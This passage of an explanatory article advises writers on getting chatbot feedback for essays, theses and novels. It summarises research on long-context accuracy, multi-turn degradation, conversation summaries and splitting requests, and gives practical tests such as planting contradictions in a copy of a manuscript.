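Gemini's score fell most on finding items, from 85.0 to 49.7. This seems to contradict *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), which found that the leading models could still look up facts almost perfectly in texts of 512,000 tokens. The results differ because *LEAPS* used simple lookups, whereas the search task in *ATLAS* asked for a particular one of eight similar items. A chatbot may therefore find a thesis's only mention of the town where Osei and Harland did their study, but confuse their sample size with those of seven other sleep studies.

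Yen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models could keep track of changes. In one task, someone hides balls under cups and swaps the cups many times, and the model has to work out where the balls end up. In another, the model sees a computer program and a long series of edits, and has to give the final wording of a few lines. The table shows average results on six such tasks. A score of 0 is the average for all 30 models across the lengths in the table and the lengths between them, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

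| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 2.03 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.81 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.92 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

At 512,000 tokens, these models were often no better than a simple guess at tracking cups, piles of coins or orders in a market. The figures are rough because each task had only 50 examples for these models. The researchers had also told the models not to write a program to work out the answer. The longer texts contained more changes, which made them harder, so the results don't show the effect of length alone. Novels also add changes as they go on, as more characters move, learn secrets and change their minds.

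In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the U-shaped pattern again, in texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses between given options and doesn't write text. All three were least accurate when the sentence with the answer was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. Chroma found no such effect with other models and another task, so it is worth checking whether a particular chatbot has this weakness instead of assuming that it does.

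Chatbots seem to handle long texts better when they reason before answering. In *ATLAS*, 11 of the 15 reasoning models lost less than a quarter of their overall score when the longest texts were included, while the non-reasoning models lost between 20% and 61%. The reasoning models may simply have been better models. Even so, the reasoning setting is the sensible choice for a long manuscript in ChatGPT, as it also has the larger context window on most plans.

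None of these tests included Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do better. The tests also didn't involve commenting on a manuscript, so their implications for writers are partly inference.

### Essays, theses and novels

At 10,700 tokens, the school essay is far shorter than the texts on which models' performance fell most. GPT-5.6 Sol tracked changes almost as well at 16,000 tokens as at 8,000. Duan's results and the small drops for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash show that length can still affect performance on essays, but it is probably a minor cause of bad comments on them. A thesis or a novel falls in the range where even the leading models got noticeably worse, and an essay together with 30 papers is well beyond that range.

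A chatbot's feedback on a long document may focus too heavily on the opening. Suppose a thesis has ten chapters of equal length, and 12 of the chatbot's 20 comments concern the first two. The model may have made little use of the rest, but it's also possible that the early chapters are weaker, or that a problem appears there first and recurs later. The writer can check by sending a later chapter, such as chapter six, by itself. If the chatbot now finds several serious faults that it hadn't mentioned, the earlier lack of comments didn't mean that the chapter was sound.

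The chatbot may also miss contradictions between distant chapters. Suppose chapter two of a thesis says that Osei and Harland did not measure exam marks, but chapter eight cites their study as evidence that marks improved. The chatbot could praise both chapters because each is consistent by itself.

A third fault is asking for something that is already in the document, as with the tomato dates. To say correctly that a thesis never discusses pupils' travel times, a model has to rule out every page, but it needs only one passage to show that the thesis does. A word search can check the claim, as it can for an essay, but telling the chatbot to look again may not help. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied models that gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer during long web searches, often with much of the context window still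 free. Prompting two of the models to continue barely reduced these failures. For one model, the rate on the hardest set of questions went from 58.2% to 57.8%. Searching the web differs from reading a thesis, but giving the chatbot the relevant chapter in a new conversation is probably better than telling it to look again.

A chatbot asked for a corrected copy of a whole chapter may also introduce errors. Chroma had models copy texts of 25 to 10,000 words in which every word but one was the same. The copies became less accurate as the texts got longer, and some models added words that weren't in the original. Claude Opus 4 sometimes offered to correct the one different word instead of copying it. Current models may copy better, but writers should still check the copy against the original with a word processor's compare tool, because a changed number is easy to miss.

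### Planting a contradiction

A writer can measure how well a chatbot handles a particular manuscript by putting in some errors and seeing whether it finds them:

1. Make a copy of the manuscript under another name, so that the errors can't get into the real one.
2. Choose five facts that the text states twice, and change one of the two statements each time. For example, chapter two might still say that the study followed 400 pupils, while chapter eight now says 900.
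3. Vary the distance. Put one pair within a chapter, one in neighbouring chapters, one at the beginning and end of the manuscript, and two in the middle chapters.
4. Start a new conversation, supply the copy and ask for all statements that contradict each other, with a quotation of both. Don't mention the number of pupils or say that there are planted errors.
5. Do the same with the original manuscript in another new conversation. Any contradictions the chatbot reports there are either false alarms or real mistakes, which the writer will want to know about anyway.

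If the chatbot misses a pair of contradictory passages, the writer can send just those two passages in a new conversation. If it still finds no conflict, length wasn't the problem, and the contradiction may be less obvious than the writer thought. If it finds the conflict at once, either the full text was too long for it to handle well or one of the passages never reached the model. If the manuscript fits, pasting it instead of uploading it helps show which happened. A chatbot that misses the conflict in an uploaded file but repeatedly finds it in pasted text was probably working from selected passages.

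Asking the chatbot to quote the sentence about 900 pupils is a less reliable way to find out. The question contains words from the sentence, so a system that selects passages may fetch it even if it didn't for the general request.

Five pairs are enough to expose a poor result, but a perfect score doesn't prove that the chatbot is reliable, because one that catches only 55% of contradictions will still find all five about one time in 20. Changed numbers are also easier to spot than most real inconsistencies, such as when a writer argues in one chapter that a weekend can't repair "sleep debt" and assumes in a later one that it can. If the chatbot misses the changed numbers, the writer shouldn't rely on it to check whether the argument is consistent.

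## Revising a draft over a long conversation

A writer who keeps revising an essay in the same conversation can fill the context window, even if the essay alone fits easily. Suppose the writer of the school essay pastes in a new version ten times, and the chatbot replies each time with 1,500 tokens of comments. Each round adds 12,200 tokens, so the conversation grows to 122,000 tokens, more than an 80,000-word thesis would use.

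When the model comments on the tenth draft, its input is 120,500 tokens long, and only 10,700 of those are the current draft. The nine older drafts take up 96,300 tokens, or 80% of the input, and the earlier comments take up the other 13,500. Over the ten rounds, the model processes about 656,000 tokens, including all the text that the product resends. With one of ChatGPT's instant models on a Plus plan, the conversation would exceed the 54,000-token window in the fifth round.

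The old drafts are also almost identical to the new one, which leads to three common faults. The first is that the chatbot may comment on a passage that no longer exists. If the writer deletes a paragraph about school buses after the sixth round, six of the ten drafts in the context window still contain it, and only the order of the messages shows which draft is current.

The second problem is that the chatbot can forget instructions. In the first round, the writer may have said that the readers are parents and asked for no comments on the reference list. By the tenth round, those two sentences are more than 100,000 tokens back in the conversation.

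Third, the chatbot may reverse its earlier advice. In round three, it might recommend cutting the explanation of sleep quality, then in round eight recommend adding one. This can happen by chance, but the new advice may also be right if the writer cut too much.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

The best-known evidence on long conversations comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took instructions that models normally receive in one message and split them across several. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will take before a boy called Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

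Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It had the complete instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation. The model under test was not told that more information would follow. It could answer any number of times and only its best answer counted, which gave it an advantage over a model with a single attempt.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and commands for other software, solving elementary maths problems, describing tables, and summarising sets of documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions. The researchers tested 15 models and ran every instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations. To check that splitting the instructions had not removed anything important, they also sent all the pieces in one message, and scores averaged 95% of those for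 the original instructions. The table shows GPT-4.1's scores out of 100.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table descriptions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

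Every model did worse on every task when the pieces came one at a time. Scores fell by an average of 39% in relative terms, so a score of 90 would drop to about 55. Length was not the main cause, since most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens.

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each instruction to separate a loss of ability from a loss of reliability. They measured ability by a model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile), and unreliability by the gap between its best and worst runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles). Ability fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the piecemeal conversations, the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

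Two models can both average 60% on ten problems in different ways. One might solve the same six problems every time, while the other can solve nine, but each in only about two runs out of three. Giving instructions piecemeal made models more like the second one, and setting the temperature to zero hardly helped. A conversation that has gone badly therefore doesn't show that the task is beyond the model.

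The models often attempted a full answer too early and then built on it. In the programming and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Later attempts were also longer, as models added to their old answers instead of replacing them. In the summarising task, where the user supplied new documents in each turn, models cited documents from the middle turns least. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to the newest documents, 13% to those from the first turn, and 8% each to those from turns two and three.

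Restating the instructions recovered part of the loss. The researchers tried this with two models on four of the tasks, leaving out table descriptions and summaries. In one version, a final message said that the model's earlier answers were wrong and listed all the pieces again. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway back to the 93.0 it scored with the original instructions. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every turn raised the score only to 65.3. Warning the model at the start that information might be missing added about one point.

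### How far this applies to an essay

A writer who pastes in the whole essay isn't revealing it in pieces, so the 39% loss can't be used to predict how essay feedback will fare. Laban and colleagues found no loss in a seventh task, translation, in which the user supplied two more sentences per turn, because a model can translate new sentences without changing its earlier work. The researchers expect problems when a task requires new text, has several requirements, and needs a different answer each time a requirement is added.

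The results apply more directly when a writer asks the chatbot to write an introduction, then to shorten it, then to aim it at parents. Comments on a complete draft depend much less on earlier turns, but writers often reveal their requirements gradually, mentioning the word limit in round two, the tutor's objection in round four and the intended readers in round six. In either case, it is sensible to repeat all the requirements that still apply whenever pasting in a new draft.

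The tasks were analytical, with answers that a program could score. The user was simulated and seldom objected to a wrong answer, though a real writer might. Laban and colleagues still expect real conversations to go worse, because real users are less orderly and may never supply all the information.

### Newer models

Laban and colleagues first released their results in May 2025, and the best models they tested are now several generations old. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent replication, tested five models on the same six tasks. All five still did worse when they received the instructions in pieces.

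| Model | Points lost, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

These figures are points, not percentages, and only the final answer counted, so they can't be compared directly with the 39%. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it took the same test as the newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% less than GPT-4o, which is an improvement, but the problem is far from solved. Summaries, the task closest to essay feedback, were the least affected. The test did not include the strongest models from late 2026.

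*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found that models did worse over several turns, even when they could look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions rather than questions split up artificially, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on follow-ups. The follow-ups may simply have been harder to answer.

### Old replies and old subjects

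Some of the trouble comes from the model's own earlier replies. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong, the result improved in 32% of cases, got worse in 11% and otherwise stayed the same. The age of the reply made almost no difference, so a writer can't easily tell which earlier comment is causing the problem.

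In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write replies for 150 real conversations and used a second model to look for faults carried over from earlier replies. The second model found them in 14% of the replies and 39% of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck with an earlier approach when the user had asked for something else. It also repeated false facts. If a chatbot once wrote that Osei and Harland followed 900 pupils, it may use that number again in round six, even though every draft has the correct 400.

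To test whether the conversation's length caused the faults, the researchers took 96 of the faulty replies, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 faults disappeared. This shows that length alone didn't cause them, but the result was almost certain, because a model can't repeat a false fact that has been removed from the conversation. Some of the faults might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with nothing changed.

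Deleting the whole conversation history made replies much worse. In one of the real conversations, the user asked for citations and then wrote "The second one is not working", which makes sense only with the earlier reply. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping it in full, or better.

A change of subject creates a similar problem. A writer might finish with the school essay and ask for help with a job application in the same conversation. For *Beyond Continuity* (2026), Sinha, Steck and colleagues joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models which earlier turns were relevant to each new message. At the joins, the correct answer was "none". In conversations of factual questions, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly listed earlier turns less than 1% of the time. In personal chats, the figures were 31%, 11% and 5%.

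A phrase announcing the change roughly halved these errors, to 18%, 5% and 2%, so it is worth telling the chatbot when the subject changes. Changes were harder to detect late in a conversation. These models are now old, and they were tested on listing relevant turns, not on writing replies. But a new draft of the same essay is probably harder to handle than a new subject, because the old draft is still on topic and only partly out of date.

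### Summaries and saved notes

Chatbot makers deal with long conversations mainly by compaction, which Anthropic describes in *Compaction*, a guide for programmers. When the input exceeds a set size, 150,000 tokens by default, Claude summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary. On later requests, the system drops everything before the summary. The standard instruction is to write down anything helpful, including "the state, next steps, learnings etc."

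The ten-round conversation would stay below the default limit, and the summary would not come until round 13. The guide describes an option that lets programmers pause at that point and put recent messages back in. Without it, even the draft the writer has just pasted in may reach the model only as part of a summary, which would be useless for comments on wording.

The Claude app summarises a conversation only when it nears the limit of the context window, which would take about 80 rounds with a million-token model and 40 with a 500,000-token one. According to Anthropic, the app also keeps the full history so that Claude can refer back to it. This makes information less likely to be lost, but Claude still has to look up the right part at the right time.

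A summary can lose the exact wording of a sentence, a condition the writer mentioned once, or the reason the writer rejected a suggestion. Without that reason, the model may repeat the suggestion. A summary can also go out of date. "The essay does not define sleep debt" may be true when the model writes the summary and false one draft later, when it still looks like an established fact about the essay.

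Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *MT-OSC*, had mixed results with a system that condenses a conversation every four turns. It cut the history by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations and mostly preserved accuracy. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.8% on arithmetic problems but fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of recalling earlier content. The system leaves a conversation alone if the user has supplied a lot of text and the replies overlap heavily. It condensed none of the conversations in the summarising task, which had the longest histories. A conversation about an essay would probably meet both conditions, so these results don't show that condensing one is safe.

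Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Seq@K*. Their models had up to five attempts at a task, with feedback after each failure. Replacing the earlier attempts with a summary made little difference in programming and in following instructions, but success fell by 14 percentage points on medical questions, 7 on research reports and 6 on tasks requiring specialised knowledge. The one-sentence summaries had worked well in the everyday conversations, but the user's own messages stayed complete and many new messages hardly depended on the history. Revising an essay is more like the repeated attempts, because each version builds on the one before.

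The notes a chatbot saves about a user are too short to hold a draft or the reasons for a decision, so the writer still has to supply both. Old notes can also affect new feedback. If one records that the user writes for parents, it may influence comments on a later version for a research seminar, and a note that a tutor liked the essay could make the next assessment kinder. A new conversation is therefore not always a fresh start, so it is worth checking the saved notes first.

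Writers can avoid most of these losses by keeping a list in their own files of the instructions that still apply, the decisions already made and the suggestions they have rejected, with reasons. Pasting the list in with each new draft puts that information next to the current text, even if the product has dropped or summarised earlier parts of the conversation.

### Whether more rounds help

Even a chatbot with perfect memory would find fewer faults in each successive round. Suppose the first draft has 20 real faults, the chatbot finds 40% of the remaining ones each time, and the writer fixes them all. Five rounds would remove about 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1 faults. If the chatbot still makes eight comments each time, only one in round five will concern an original fault. The others will be trivial or mistaken, or will ask the writer to undo earlier changes. It makes sense to stop when most of the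 comments are of this kind.

Several of the studies described here have tested models that revise their own work, as a chatbot does when a writer asks it to improve a text it wrote. None follows a writer's essay through ten rounds of comments.

Reconsidering an answer without new information does little to improve a model's accuracy. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), people and five models answered questions and then had a chance to change their answers. People improved on all three tasks. The models' accuracy hardly changed on multiple-choice maths questions, and when they estimated a film reviewer's score out of ten from the text of the review, all five models' errors grew, by 5% to 29%. People had started with larger errors on that task, so they had more room to improve. The models were mostly from 2024, but tests with two from the GPT-5 series showed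 the same pattern. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure about that mark?" is therefore unlikely to produce a more accurate one.

The effect of repeated revision depends on the task. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) asked four models to improve research ideas, code and maths solutions over 12 rounds. With ideas and code, any gains came early. Claude Sonnet 4's code passed up to 90% of the tests in the first round, but success rates often fell close to zero by the fourth. In maths, a small Llama model improved late, especially when asked to explain each step in more detail. It scored about 82% on very difficult problems, which is surprisingly high for such a small model, but another AI model marked the answers.

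The fall in code quality probably exaggerates the danger for writers. In each round, the models received only their last version and a request to improve it, so the code could easily drift from its original purpose. A chatbot normally keeps the original request in its context window. The results on how requests were worded are more useful to writers. Repeated requests to "improve it" often stopped helping after a few rounds or made the work worse, while specific requests changed the intended quality. For example, when Claude was asked to make ideas more practical, they had almost perfect feasibility scores by the eighth round. The Llama model's ideas, by contrast, grew to more than 16 times their original length with hardly any new phrases.

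Models don't always act on feedback, even when it is specific. In the *Seq@K* experiments, Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 842 revisions, and it rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% some and 22% none. In one task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to give advice on earning extra money and decline other questions, but it answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. It kept the answer in all four revisions after being told that it should have declined, and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then commissions.

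The models also differed in when they improved. On tasks requiring specialised knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on the first retry, whereas four other models made 20% to 33% of theirs. One extra round may therefore be enough with some chatbots but not others.

The content of the feedback made a larger difference. On the same kind of task, models told only that they had failed fixed 34% of the requirements they had missed, no better than starting again without any feedback (37%). Criticism from a model without the marking criteria was no more useful (37%), but criticism based on the criteria raised the figure to 74%. A user who writes "Make this paragraph better" tells the chatbot little more than that the paragraph has failed. A more useful request specifies what to change, such as "Say that Osei and Harland did not measure exam marks, and keep it under 100 words."

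Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous version had met. A chatbot asked to shorten a paragraph might drop the word "may" from "may improve attendance", so the writer should also check the parts it wasn't asked to change.

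## Splitting the work into separate requests

Most published advice on getting feedback from a chatbot is to ask for less at a time. OpenAI's *Prompting fundamentals* (2026) recommends breaking big tasks into smaller steps, and university writing centres give students similar instructions. Writers can divide the work in four main ways, each of which targets different faults.

| Way of splitting | Typical request | Faults it should prevent |
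|---|---|---|
| By passage | "Check the grammar of this paragraph." | Overlooked text, too many comments at once |
| By criterion | "Comment only on the use of evidence." | Comments that blend several subjects, halo |
| By stage | "Comment on this outline." | Polishing sentences that the writer later cuts |
| By conversation | A new chat with the latest draft and a short brief | Comments based on old drafts and old replies |

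The university handouts cite no experiments that compare splitting a request with sending it whole. Research done for other purposes supports some of their advice, and the rest is based on custom.

### Advice written for older models

The idea goes back at least to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, which got some simple logic questions wrong. In an early guide, OpenAI argued that these mistakes didn't prove the model was incapable of logic, because a better prompt could sometimes correct them. Remedies included adding "Let's think step by step" and splitting a complex task into simpler ones.

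Both remedies give the model intermediate results to work from. Suppose someone asks how much extra sleep the pupils in Osei and Harland's invented study got over five school nights. A model that first writes "5 × 25 = 125 minutes" then only has to convert that to two hours and five minutes, while a model that has to answer at once has no intermediate result to use.

In the GPT-4 period, OpenAI still advised splitting complex tasks because they tended to have higher error rates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases prompt guide for better ChatGPT and LLM performance*. In its 2024 guide *Chain prompts*, Anthropic warned that the more tasks a request contains, the more likely Claude is to skip one or do it badly. It therefore suggested separate requests for researching, outlining, writing and formatting an essay.

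Machine Learning Mastery's *Writing an Essay with ChatGPT*, a 2023 tutorial, is an example of this approach. It first asks for a whole essay on whether technology weakens people's ability to think, then builds a second one from separate requests for three arguments, more examples, an introduction and a conclusion. The tutorial presents the second essay as better, but this is one person's opinion of one essay. It also doesn't mention that the second essay's introduction announces only social skills, the subject of the previous request, although the three arguments cover critical thinking, creativity and social skills.

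The companies' newer guides rely less on splitting. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude now handles most multistep reasoning internally, but that separate requests are still useful for inspecting intermediate results or enforcing the order of the steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns developers that old prompts often spell out the process because earlier models needed the help, and that doing so now can produce mechanical answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking* reports that OpenAI's guide for everyday users recommends starting with the desired result and describing the process only when it matters.

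OpenAI's *Prompting* (2025, updated September 2026) recommends combining related instructions in one request "rather than fragmenting them into many smaller prompts", but further down the same page it recommends splitting up requests with many parts. The two tips are compatible if "related" means "about the same piece of work". OpenAI may also have left the older tip in when updating the page.

None of these guides reports test results for its advice on splitting. If the companies are right about their newer models, the best remaining reason to split the work is that a person can check a small piece more easily than a large one.

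### By passage

*Ethical AI Use During the Writing Process*, a handout from the Austin Peay State University Writing Center in Tennessee, tells students to submit one paragraph at a time for copyediting, so that the AI can focus and students don't get too much feedback at once. Coventry University also suggests checking small parts of a text, and OpenAI's *Draft and Revise Academic Documents in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends starting with one section, one summary or one type of revision.

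The first reason is weak for the school essay, because length has little effect on current models at 10,700 tokens, but it is stronger for a thesis. The second reason has some support from the test in which GPT-5.1's feedback was closer to instructors' feedback when it could make only one comment per paragraph.

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* examines when splitting a long text improves a model's results. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) attributes errors to three sources: connections between pieces that the model misses when it reads them separately, confusion that grows with length, and mistakes in combining the results. Splitting reduces the confusion but makes room for the other two. In a simple version of the argument, a text of n tokens causes confusion of c·nᵃ, where c and a are constants. If the writer cuts the text into k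 equal pieces, the total becomes

k · c(n/k)ᵃ = c·nᵃ / kᵃ⁻¹

If confusion grows in proportion to the text's length (a = 1), the pieces together cause as much confusion as the whole, and splitting gains nothing. If it grows with the square of the length (a = 2), eight equal pieces together cause an eighth as much. Splitting therefore helps only when confusion grows faster than the text and the reduction exceeds what the model loses by reading the pieces separately. Under those conditions, the researchers found that a weaker model working on pieces could beat a more advanced one that read everything at once.

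Several automatic reviewers of scientific papers work through a text in pieces. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes one that checks the writing section by section and must quote the original sentence for each problem it reports. It labels clear mistakes as errors and matters of style as suggestions, which leaves the decision to the author. OpenAIReview, the subject of *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), runs a fixed list of checks on each passage. Its developers also want it to catch conflicts between distant sections, such as a symbol that no longer matches its definition.

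Dividing the work into steps doesn't guarantee a better review. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in real papers and counted how many each system found. On astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors with a single request. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which works in several steps, found 40.7%, while Skepthical, another multistep system, found about 71%. The systems differ in more than the number of steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work.

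The main drawback of splitting by passage is that the chatbot can't detect contradictions between passages. If an essay with 100 factual claims is split into eight equal passages, only 576 of the 4,950 pairs of claims fall within a single passage, so the chatbot never compares the other 88%. It may also flag a term as undefined when an earlier passage defined it.

### By criterion

The University of Roehampton's *Using AI for feedback on your assessment* suggests asking the tool to do only one thing at a time. This should prevent what the University of Calgary's *Using AI for Writing Feedback* calls "conflated feedback", where a chatbot with several tasks may blend its comments into one general response. Calgary's solution is to keep a single request but list structure, argumentation and use of sources under separate headings, describing what to look for under each.

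At least one college accepts blended feedback. The College of Southern Idaho's *Student Prompts for AI Feedback on Writing* covers strengths and weaknesses, clarity, development and questions for reflection in one prompt, then offers a second prompt for students who want a response that combines these points.

The best evidence for separate requests comes from the audit of twelve models, in which five of six cheaper models showed less halo when they marked each criterion separately. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison for comments rather than marks.

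*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that models agreed with human markers more closely on one overall score than on scores for separate traits. For the trait scores, short keyword lists generally worked better than long descriptions of the criteria. A writer who asks about one criterion at a time is therefore better off ignoring the marks and using the comments, which are easier to check against the text.

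Some kinds of request are also likely to get more useful answers than others. The University of Waterloo's *AI and the Writing Process* separates descriptive feedback from suggestions for improvement, and warns that ChatGPT's suggestions are often generic. In *Virtual Comments*, the essayist Gwern proposes separate streams of comments on typing errors, style, confusing passages, terminology, related work and criticism, ordered roughly by how likely they are to help the author. This is an untested proposal for a website, but a chatbot's remarks on typing errors plausibly need less sorting than its objections to an argument.

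More requests also produce more comments, including wrong ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) gives the example of a model that lists 10 possible problems each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding a critical one. After ten independent readings, the chance that it has found the critical problem is 65%, but the writer may have 100 comments to read. Google's tool reviews the paper in segments, then checks the results and removes duplicates before it writes one report. A writer using an ordinary chatbot has to check the comments and remove the duplicates themselves.

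Calgary's headings are a sensible compromise for an essay, because they need only one request. If the three parts of the reply repeat each other, the writer can still send separate requests.

### By stage

A writer can also ask for different kinds of help at different stages. *A Student's Guide to Writing with ChatGPT*, written by Dixit for OpenAI, has students get feedback on an outline and later ask ChatGPT for a reverse outline, which lists each paragraph's main point to show whether the order makes sense. OpenAI similarly divides workplace writing into planning, drafting, revising, and formatting the text for its readers.

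*ChatGPT*, by the psychology lecturer Emily Nordmann, divides the work more carefully. Students first submit an essay plan, and the chatbot has to ask up to five questions before it comments. They then request feedback on the draft under each marking criterion. For the final edit, ChatGPT must show every original sentence beside its suggested version and explain the change. Nordmann was concerned that it would otherwise edit the whole essay and change its meaning. She also tells students not to use it to find sources.

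Working on the structure before the sentences avoids wasted effort. If the writer of the school essay polishes all eight sections and then cuts two, a quarter of that work is lost. Writing teachers often teach this order, but none of the guides includes a test of whether it improves a chatbot's comments. Seeing the two versions of a sentence side by side has a more obvious benefit, because it makes a missing "may" much easier to spot.

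When a chatbot works in stages, a mistake at one stage can affect all the later ones. If the chatbot's outline wrongly records that Osei and Harland measured exam marks, every later request that includes the outline will contain the error. Google Cloud's *Break down complex tasks into simpler prompts* distinguishes chained requests, where each uses the result of the one before, from requests that can run in parallel. Stages form a chain, but requests for comments on evidence and clarity can run in parallel.

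### By conversation

The University of Calgary's handout also warns that a chatbot may carry over parts of its earlier replies after the student changes the subject. Students can tell the chatbot that the subject has changed, tell it not to repeat earlier feedback, or start a new conversation. Students following the Idaho instructions put the draft in a new chat from the start.

This method has the most experimental support of the four ways to split the work. In experiments, removing a model's earlier replies often corrected its mistakes, and restating all the instructions in one message recovered part of the performance that models lost in long conversations. The experiments didn't involve essays, but old drafts and outdated comments are obvious sources of the same problems.

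When a context window fills up, Anthropic recommends considering a new conversation instead of continuing from a summary of the old one. However, this advice is for agents that can read their notes and earlier work from files. In an ordinary chat, the writer has to supply that information in a brief.

For the school essay, the brief might state that the readers are parents, that the limit is 8,000 words and that the phrase "may improve attendance" must keep the word "may". It should also explain that the writer cut the paragraph on school buses because the evidence was poor, so that the chatbot doesn't suggest adding one. The brief needs only about 200 words. It should leave out the writer's own opinion of the essay and any praise from a tutor.

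Contradictory instructions in the brief may do more harm with newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better than its predecessors but can be more sensitive to its context, and unclear or conflicting guidance may make it stop early. It is therefore better to delete instructions that no longer apply than to add new ones below them.

### What a shortened context leaves out

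A brief, an outline or a summary leaves things out, and a chatbot may assume they are missing from the essay too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports 37 cases in which an AI reviewer complained that a paper lacked information it contained. The researchers blame the reviewers' habit of summarising their material when it exceeded the context limit. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in one of their examples the information was in an unlabelled section, which a model could overlook even with the full text.

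A study from September 2026 found a more general cost. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models on tasks in which each step depended on the previous ones. In one task, a model had to keep several account balances up to date through a series of operations. In another, it had to make a series of edits to a short string of characters, and a third required it to follow the changing value of one variable among distractions. Each task had between 2 and 32 steps, and Mittal presented it in three ways:

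- The model received one instruction per turn and kept the full history.
- It received one instruction per turn, but kept only the recent history and a record of the current state.
- It received all the instructions in one message.

Success fell as the number of steps grew, and it fell fastest with the shortened history. Mittal measured the decline in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened one and 0.40 with a single message. At these rates, a model that succeeded on 80% of two-step tasks in all three conditions would succeed on 41% of 32-step tasks with the full history, 20% with the shortened one and 45% with a single message. In the experiment, success with a single message started lower, so one instruction per turn with the full history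 did best at every length.

Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The chances for each step multiply, as they do for the tokens of a reference, so a model that gets each step right with probability r gets all H steps right with probability r^H.

In a fourth task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by looking up one link at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 100% of attempts with two or four steps, 67% with eight and 27% with sixteen. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 100% at four steps to 20% at eight. Models seldom recovered from a mistake, and in long tasks their accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

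The study has several weaknesses. It tested small or old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The success rates on the fourth task are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 attempts. Some projections don't follow from the formula. For example, with the study's average r of 0.61, eight steps should succeed about 2% of the time, but Mittal gives 42%.

The conclusion about length is also too broad. Thirty-two short instructions are far shorter than a thesis, so the experiment can't show that long texts are harmless. The shortened history also removed some of the model's own earlier work, as Mittal points out. Removing an outdated draft is different, because the model no longer needs it.

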